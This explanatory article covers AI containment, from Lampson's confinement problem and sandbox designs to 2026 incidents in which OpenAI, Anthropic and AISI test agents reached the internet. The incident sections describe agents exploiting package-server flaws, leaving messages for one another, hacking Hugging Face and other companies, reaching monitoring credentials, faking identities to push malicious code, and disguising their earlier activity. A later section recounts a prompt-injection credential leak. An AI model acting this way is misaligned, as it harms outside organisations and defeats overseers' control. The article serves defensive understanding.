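# Evaluating proposed methods for containing advanced AI systems

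## What does it mean to contain an AI system?

Containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach and affect, whatever the system is trying to do. Older texts call it "boxing". Containment measures range from running a program in a restricted environment to keeping a reliable way to switch it off. AI developers rely on them when they train and test agents, which are AI models that carry out many steps on their own, running code and using software tools. Containment drew wide public attention in 2026, when several developers disclosed that agents had escaped the environments meant to hold them.

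### Containment and alignment

Alignment, by contrast, means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Suppose a developer tests an agent by asking it to repair a faulty program until it passes some automatic checks. The agent works on a machine that may download software packages (ready-made components on which most programs rely) from one server and may contact nothing else. Alignment affects whether the agent repairs the program honestly or looks for a way to pass the checks without repairing it. In either case, containment affects what the agent can reach, such as the file that holds the answers, a colleague's computer, or the open internet. A well-built machine may prevent an agent with poor aims from doing damage. Containment also matters when an agent's aims are good, because the agent may still do damage on a badly built machine if it misreads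 an instruction or somebody gives it a false one.

Developers want containment as well as alignment, partly because alignment is not yet reliable. In May 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that writes about AI risk. These incidents show that training alone does not always keep agents within their instructions, though the count doesn't give a failure rate.

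*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes another problem, which arises in testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Developers learn what a new system can do, and what it is disposed to do, mainly by testing it. If the system is capable enough to do harm during a test, they can't find out whether testing is safe without risking that harm, so they have to contain the system before they test it.

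They illustrated the point with a system trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players had already found bugs in such games that let them run their own code. A capable system would treat those bugs as part of the game's world and could raise its score by exploiting them. It might get into the software running the game, and then into the server underneath, gaining a higher score at each step. An objective that nobody thought to bound would be enough to cause this, even if the system had no hostility or interest in the outside world. The example is a thought experiment, and the three researchers allowed that the outcome might be harmless.

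Containment could not replace alignment, because developers build these systems to use them. An agent that does well in testing goes on to handle people's files and email, and that work requires looser restrictions than the test.

### From Lampson to agent sandboxes

Computer scientists studied the underlying problem decades before there were AI agents to confine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program might pass the data to its owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it, whereas a program that did its job badly would at least leave wrong answers as evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

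Lampson's note sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places the confined program can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels have a proper use but can carry more information than they should. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, where a dishonest program could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can observe the slowdown. Such a signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

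A confined program cannot leak information if it calls no other program and keeps no memory from one use to the next. Lampson judged such total isolation "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The workable alternative was to trust the operating system's core, list every channel through it, and block each one. Where blocking a channel took too many resources, the customer could accept a cap on how much it can carry. Lampson conceded that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The same limit applies to AI containers, because their builders can close only the channels they have thought of.

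By the early 2000s, writers on advanced AI were discussing how to contain a program when the program itself, rather than its dishonest owner, was the adversary. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, define boxing as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world except through limited communication with a human liaison. The early proposals they list include physical isolation with no control over machinery, limits on what passes between the system and people, periodic memory resets, and a simulated world in which any hostile intentions would become apparent first. The two difficulties they see are closing the technical escape routes and ensuring that the keepers are not talked into opening the box. They think boxing may add some safety during development but is unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term.

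Babcock and colleagues moved the discussion towards engineering by listing what a container should do. It should block unintended inputs and outputs, keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control, and run checks that can halt the system. It should also make every run repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and stop parallel tests from communicating with one another. Several of these requirements serve more to make test results trustworthy than to prevent escape. If the system has edited a log, developers can't rely on it, even if the system never left its machine. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues found no software that met all the requirements, though they thought developers could build it largely from existing parts.

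Present-day agents run in environments that give them much more contact with the outside world. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, each agent had its own virtual machine with storage that lasted between sessions, an email account and access to a private chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, partly by sending them messages. This suggests that containment now has to control which messages reach an agent, as well as keep the agent from getting out. Krebs on Security (2026) describes isolation as a way for operators to control who and what can talk to their agents, since agents are prone to "prompt injection", in which someone plants text where an agent will read it, with instructions that lead the agent to disregard its safeguards.

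### The main measures

Some measures prevent an unwanted action, some detect it, and some respond to it.

Most preventive measures start from the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Some sandboxes are operating-system rules about which files and resources a program may use. Others are virtual machines, in which software imitates a whole computer inside a real one. Babcock and colleagues judged both types clearly better than nothing but not airtight, since security researchers kept finding flaws in them.

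An air gap physically separates a computer from every outside network. It removes many channels at once, but it makes the machine considerably harder to work on, and the people working on it may reconnect it to get around a minor technical problem. An air gap also does little to meet the other requirements on the 2016 list, such as accurate logs.

Egress is any permitted route by which data or requests leave a sandbox. Egress limits are a less drastic measure that restricts these routes to a short list of approved destinations. Containment then depends on what those destinations can do or pass on.

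An "oracle" is a system that can act only by answering questions. The strictest version picks from a few multiple-choice answers, which leaves very little room for persuasion or hidden messages. Babcock and colleagues noted that it is also of very little use. A looser version writes free text, which Bloom and Multicore still count as some risk because a person reads it.

Tripwires and monitoring are methods of detection. A tripwire is a preset condition that raises an alarm or halts the system when met; the system should be unable to remove it or examine it closely. Monitoring is continuous inspection of the system's actions, messages, network traffic or written reasoning. It can pick up patterns that nobody specified, whereas a tripwire catches only what its designer foresaw. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intrusion into its own systems by AI agents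 when its detection software connected several separate signals (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers cannot contain what they cannot see, and that detection has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

Shut-off, or the "kill switch", is the means and procedure for stopping a running system. The procedure matters as much as the switch, because somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and know which machines to stop. An off-button within easy reach is one of the cheapest measures to install.

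In the programming test, the measures would sit as follows.

| Measure | Main job | Place in the programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Prevent | The agent works in a virtual machine, apart from the developer's own files |
| Air gap | Prevent | No link to the package server; the developer copies packages across by hand |
| Egress limits | Prevent | Requests to the package server go through, and all others fail |
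| Restricted output (oracle) | Prevent | The agent chooses among listed repairs and runs no code |
| Tripwire | Detect, sometimes respond | An alarm on the answer file, which no honest repair needs |
| Monitoring | Detect | A person or a second model reviews commands and network traffic |
| Shut-off | Respond | The developer stops the virtual machine and cancels its access rights |

A developer would not use all seven methods together. The air gap would make the egress limits pointless, and the oracle would change what is being tested. For methods that can be combined, Babcock and colleagues recommended overlapping layers, so that the AI could attack an outer layer only after an inner one had failed. They wanted the detection systems in the outer layers, where they would be harder for the AI to notice and disable. The benefit depends on the layers failing separately, since one fault that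 opens several of them leaves the developer with much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

### Four kinds of event

News reports tend to describe any failure of these measures as an AI "escaping" or "going rogue". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that such phrases conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. According to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out had both happened by October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

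Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it constantly, and Sourbut treats it as a costly but largely manageable risk for anything connected to the internet. Breaking out ordinarily means reaching something outside the environment that was supposed to confine the system. The agent in the programming test would break out if it got a request through to any site besides the package server, and it would break in if it then entered a stranger's computer. Either can happen without the other. An agent given full internet access from the start could break into a system without breaking out of anything, and an agent that escapes its sandbox may not break into anyone's system.

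A full escape would leave the system running where its developer could no longer shut it down, for example as a copy on hardware the developer does not control. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant in a Washington scenario exercise recalls that the players unplugged servers worldwide but still lost, because the shutdown took months and by then a copy was hidden on a few other computers. The game reflects what its designers and players found plausible and is not evidence that current systems could do the same.

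Infiltration by an insider does not require breaking out of containment. If the agent passes its test and the company puts it to work on the real code, it will need passwords and permissions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes how an agent with legitimate access might pursue its own aims, gathering data and influence through steps that are each permitted. A sandbox does not help against this, and egress limits help little. Narrower permissions and monitoring for patterns across many steps might help more.

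Confusing the four makes people talk past each other, and Sourbut expects it to make them overreact to some events and be complacent about others. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and then hacked into Hugging Face for material that might help with the test. These facts are largely undisputed, and they describe a breakout followed by a break-in. ABC News' headline, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), suggests something close to a full escape, while in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, the security expert Oli Buckley rejects the "rogue" label. Readers who take the incident for a full escape will conclude that off-switches have already failed, and those who hear only that no AI went rogue may miss that another company suffered a real intrusion. The word "rogue" adds to the confusion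 because some people use it to describe a motive, whereas Sourbut uses it to describe the activity, whatever the motive.

### Usefulness against isolation

An AI system needs some connection to the outside to be useful, and every such connection is a possible way out. In the programming test, the only connection is to the package server, and the developer cannot remove it because the faulty program will not run without its packages.

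Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, which stores downloaded software components. The instructions changed what the receiving agents did. The cache was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and sharing it violated Babcock and colleagues' requirement that parallel tests stay isolated from one another. Green also worries that personal agents belonging to different people could influence one another in the same way through email, chat and shared documents. Blocking those channels would remove most of the reason for having a personal agent.

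So developers have to choose how much usefulness to give up. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens developers. "Light" measures are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, "medium" ones noticeably slow the system or the work on it, and "heavy" ones severely reduce its value. They considered light containment sufficient for research at the time but doubted that it would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Earlier writers had mostly studied heavy measures, which are attractive because it might be possible to prove them effective against particular weaknesses. But competing developers seemed unlikely to accept the burden, so Babcock and colleagues called for research on less burdensome containers that developers might use.

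## What happened when containment failed in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attempts hacking exercises so that testers can judge what it could do if misused. They had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden the model's full ability. Without them, the testers depended more on containment than they would with a released product. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

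### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI runs tests like these in cloud sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had cut off internet access for many of them and intended most agents to work in isolation from one another. The agents could still install software packages from an internal server, which ran a commercial product called Artifactory and could download packages from the internet. OpenAI wanted this arrangement, which was much like the programming test described earlier, to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and let staff trace network activity to a particular model.

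The agents got past this barrier by exploiting flaws in the package server that OpenAI had not known about, and they reached the internet through the server. They also used the server to exchange messages, which made it one of Lampson's storage channels. At first they needed no flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login and one agent could leave a file where others would find it.

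In its full technical report, OpenAI dates the first signals to May. On 8 May an agent needed documents it could not open for a spreadsheet task, and it tried and failed to reach them through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

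A month later the agents gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff investigating it found that agents in an evaluation were using the server to exchange messages and to reach further into the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The activity continued until 4 July, when its volume made the server fail. On 5 July responders found signs of the takeover, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had found a new way onto the internet and a new way to leave messages.

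The repair failed partly because the people in charge of it, according to OpenAI, did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the company had detected the breakout in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But the information did not reach anyone who would stop the tests. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

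The tests that resumed included ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it from 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board by 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July,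 so the counts leave out the agents active in May and June and those that later broke into OpenAI's own network.

By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the unsolved 198. Many agents already had the answers to submit, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew took part in the attack, so the refusals did little to protect Hugging Face.

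Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected its own agents to it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came 54 days after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation.

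The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used someone's account at another company to store material for the attack. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public.

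The damage could have been worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report said that whenever the agent issued a potentially destructive command to the cloud service, it chose a setting that only simulates the result. No safeguard had required the agent to use that setting.

OpenAI also suffered a serious intrusion. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked machines. Axios reported that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The breakout had therefore begun to threaten a second safeguard, the monitoring meant to detect it. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

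OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find and shut down every version of the model family behind most of the attack. It began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July. The next day it blocked the evaluation altogether, cut the research sandboxes' outbound access and began removing the package server from that environment. It had reported all work with the model family as shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too.

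For the longer term, OpenAI is placing two independent layers of network control around high-risk code and hardening or removing the services that code can reach. It has expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and is drafting clearer rules on who must be told about a problem and who can stop a run. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Some of these measures were still plans when OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

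### Anthropic's unsealed test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which this could have happened and reports three incidents across six runs.

In each case, Claude was attempting a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environment. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the machines had live internet access, which Claude could use without defeating any barrier. Anthropic thought the environment had no link to the internet and told Claude so in its instructions.

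The reviewers started on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after they saw signs of internet access. They identified the three incidents by 24 July, and Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

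The first incident caused the most serious harm and involved four runs of one exercise. The exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

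The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 acknowledged the evidence in its written reasoning but continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package might be a real attack, but then became convinced again that everything was simulated. The research model concluded that its target was unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Anthropic thinks this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it.

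The developers falsely told Claude that nothing it could reach was real, which weakened Claude's own restraint, the one safeguard that might have made up for the open connection. A model that knows it has internet access may hold back from attacking a stranger's server, and Anthropic thinks more accurate instructions might have changed what Claude did. But the Opus 4.7 runs suggest that accurate instructions would not have been enough in every case.

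In a later assessment, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it by overlooking a set of runs that also had internet access, and staff discovered it in August while putting together records for METR. Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. Because the count rose after the first search, four is best treated as a minimum.

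Anthropic committed to monitoring its evaluations continuously, improving its investigation tools and checking its suppliers' environments more rigorously. It also concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system in which its models run. A capable agent can harm others if a test network turns out to be connected to outside systems. Testers could overlook this risk when they regarded a purely fictional network as low-risk because it contained nothing worth stealing.

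### The AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI's agents caused an incident even though their sandbox worked. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

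AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. One agent left offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. As in OpenAI's case, agents that were supposed to be working separately had found somewhere to leave messages, this time on a public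 website.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was by far the quickest response of the three, but the alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

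AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects. It gives much of the credit to people outside the institute. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

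Several choices by the testers contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved.

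AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation, which they could previously grant by default. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It has begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which seems wise given what Anthropic's second search found.

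### A barrier defeated, misconfigured or left out

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the environment should have prevented | Internet access, and contact between agents | Contact with anything outside a simulated network | Access to AISI's other systems |
| Kind of failure | Barrier defeated | Barrier misconfigured | Permissions wider than the task required |
| Who noticed | OpenAI staff in May and June, without stopping the tests; Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's security monitoring on 19 July | Anthropic, when it searched old records | AISI's security monitoring |
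| Time from first outside activity to effective response | 54 days | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; seven for the fourth | Three days |
| Known harm | 41 Hugging Face servers, credentials, four private repositories; OpenAI's own research cluster | Credentials and data from real companies; a malicious package run on 15 systems | No lasting harm found; attempts to deceive real people |
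| Main changes to containment | Independent layers of network control; fewer and harder shared services | Stricter checks on suppliers' environments; continuous monitoring | Internet access only where justified; finer network controls; live monitoring |

The three kinds of failure call for different remedies. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but the agents were good enough at finding unknown flaws to get past it. A developer in that position needs multiple, stronger barriers. Anthropic's models didn't need that skill, because their sandbox had mistakenly been left connected to the internet, and they relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A stronger sandbox would not have helped if it had still been left connected, but trying to reach an outside website from inside it before the first run would probably have exposed the mistake. At AISI, that check would have found nothing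 wrong, because the connection was intentional. The remedy there was to ask whether agents that needed to download tools also needed to be able to write to strangers.

Real incidents do not always fit one category. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, but they also benefited from a shared login that gave each of them more access than its task required. None of the categories covers the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, which was a failure of response. Sourbut's distinction between breaking out and breaking in is also hard to apply to Anthropic's models. They broke in, but whether they also broke out depends on whether an unsealed environment counts as confinement.

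The numbers do not show which organisation's models are more dangerous. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's figures imply that 9 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. But every AISI agent had internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic was searching a large and varied collection of runs for the few that had gone wrong. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. Similarly, the 700 OpenAI agents cannot be counted as 700 separate decisions to attack, because they were recruiting and helping one another.

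How long an incident lasted is also a poor guide to the harm it did. The January incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for longest, but the agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face in only about three days, from 11 to 13 July. A weekly review of the records would have been quick compared with all these cases except AISI's, but it could still have come too late for Hugging Face.

Most of these facts come from the organisations that had the failures. Outside investigators examined one week of OpenAI's case, and both Anthropic and AISI announced plans for METR to review theirs. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is analysing the AISI case together with its own, since Mythos 5 was involved in both.

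### The European Commission's response

By 1 August, two days after Anthropic's disclosure, the European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of models like theirs. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of those powers. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

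Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

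It is not clear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. It requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models but exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the point in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does cover such tests, the Act will do little to regulate containment at the stage when developers know least about what a model can do and are most likely to have switched off its other safeguards.

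## How well does a sandbox hold a capable model?

A sandbox has to control network connections, which the agents used to escape in the 2026 incidents. It also has to keep a program from taking over the computer that runs it, and the methods for doing this differ widely in strength and in the resources they require.

### Levels of isolation

A program can do very little without the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. To open a file or send data, the program makes a request to the kernel, known as a "system call". Most sandboxes either limit these requests or change which kernel receives them. A sandbox's "trusted computing base" is everything that must work correctly for the barrier to hold, so a larger base has more places for a flaw.

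The lightest method restricts a single process, or running program. The process uses the computer's ordinary kernel, which checks each request against a list of rules. Seccomp on Linux filters system calls, while Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux limit which files and connections a program can reach. Programs run at close to full speed. But operators have to trust the whole kernel and get the rules right, since a rule that is too permissive lets the agent out even if the software has no flaws. Willison distrusts a looser method, used in some agent products, that lists commands an agent may run without approval. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

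Containers package a program with the files it needs and restrict its view of the machine. They start quickly, and most developers already use them. However, all the containers on a machine send their system calls to the same kernel. A flaw in that kernel affects every container, as the software company Stacklok points out in *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access*. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* advises against running any untrusted program on a shared kernel. It notes that OpenAI's agents escaped a container around part of the package server by exploiting a kernel flaw.

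An intermediate kernel reduces this exposure by sitting between the contained program and the computer's kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, handles most system calls itself and passes on only a narrow set, so flaws in the computer's kernel are harder to reach. Operators have to trust gVisor instead. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some that need unusual kernel features don't run at all.

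A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on imitation hardware, and software called the hypervisor keeps it apart from the real computer, or host. An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine is still inside the virtual machine, which is why cloud providers often combine the two. Unikraft's *the mighty microvm* puts the hypervisor at about 250,000 lines of code, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions, though no single computer uses them all. Unikraft sells small virtual machines, and its figure is favourable. An ordinary virtual machine also relies on software that imitates disks, displays and network cards, and a flaw in that software can open a way to the host. Firecracker, a minimal design, leaves out most of these devices.

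Virtual machines take longer to start and need memory for a second operating system. They are also awkward to use with the graphics processors that AI work often requires. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues warned that these processors run complex internal software and share memory with the host, without the protections that ordinary processors have. The problem with graphics processors is smaller when an agent's model runs on other servers and the agent uses the sandbox only to execute code.

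Giving the agent a separate computer removes the shared processor and memory, and with them the hypervisor flaws and most of the covert channels that Lampson described. Operators still have to trust the network equipment that connects the computer to anything else, as well as the computer's firmware, the built-in software that can survive a complete wipe of the disk. A developer who runs thousands of tests in parallel would need thousands of machines or have to wait while a few are cleaned and reused.

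An air gap removes the network as well, but information can still get out through the people who carry data in and out. It can also leak through the faint radio signals that every computer gives off, which vary with the work it is doing. Shielding against these signals exists, but Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, found it mainly in military use. They add that disconnecting a computer does not stop an AI system from altering the hardware in ways that persist after the test.

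| Level | What operators must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The whole host kernel and the list of rules | Effort in writing the rules; little loss of speed |
| Container | The host kernel, which all containers share, and the container software | Little loss of speed |
| Intermediate kernel | The intermediate kernel and the few requests it passes on | Slower system calls; some programs fail |
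| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the imitation devices | Start-up time and memory; awkward with graphics processors |
| Separate computer | Firmware and network equipment | A whole machine for each agent |
| Air gap | People, the media they carry and the shielding | No live data or downloads |

The table ranks methods by how hard it is to take over the host, which is only part of the risk. AISI's agents ran in virtual machines but still sent messages to strangers, because they had open internet access. A plain container with no network would have been safer against that kind of harm. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* likewise argues that agents need networks that block everything by default, as well as stronger isolation.

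### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, is one of the fuller public descriptions of a working design. It covers customer products, not the test environments that failed that year. Anthropic wanted to limit the "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. It had at first relied on users to approve each risky action by Claude Code, its programming agent. Users approved about 93% of the requests and became less attentive as requests accumulated.

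Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main products. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Claude can do little damage there, but it can't do much lasting work either. Anthropic's main concern, as is usual for a cloud company, is keeping customers apart from one another and from its own systems.

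Claude Code has to work with the files and tools on a programmer's own computer, so Anthropic restricts its processes with Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Claude can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Because Claude can work within these limits without asking for approval, approval requests fell by 84%. Claude still asks when it needs to go beyond the limits, which Anthropic accepts because most users are programmers who can judge an unusual command.

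Claude Cowork does general office work, and most of its users could not judge such a command. It runs code in a full virtual machine. The user picks a folder to share and can make it read-only or forbid deletions. The only other part of the computer that the virtual machine can access is a folder of Claude's own settings.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the part that decides what to do next. Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the decision-making part outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out some add-on tools, which were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic thinks moving the agent had minimal effect on security, since any code Claude runs still runs inside the virtual machine. Even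 so, both changes put more software outside the virtual machine to make the product work better.

Cowork keeps the user's passwords and access keys outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine receives a temporary key with limited rights, which Anthropic can cancel separately. Code in the sandbox can't leak a credential that never enters it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Willison describes a related technique in which the agent sees only a placeholder. A proxy, a program that relays requests, swaps in the real key when the agent contacts an approved destination. The agent can't leak the real key, but it can still misuse the access that the key provides, for example by sending a damaging email from the user's account.

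Anthropic limits outbound traffic to a list of approved destinations. One of the four risks it says it missed involved this list, which included the address of Anthropic's own servers because Cowork can't function without contacting them. Someone outside the company reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything anyone can do there. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own temporary key.

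Another missed risk was that Claude Code read the settings in a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code without the user's agreement. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user answers.

In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are meant to detect when Claude departs from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped this.

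The fourth risk was that stronger isolation can make it harder to detect what goes wrong inside a sandbox. Companies that considered using Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers them records of what happened, but admits that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

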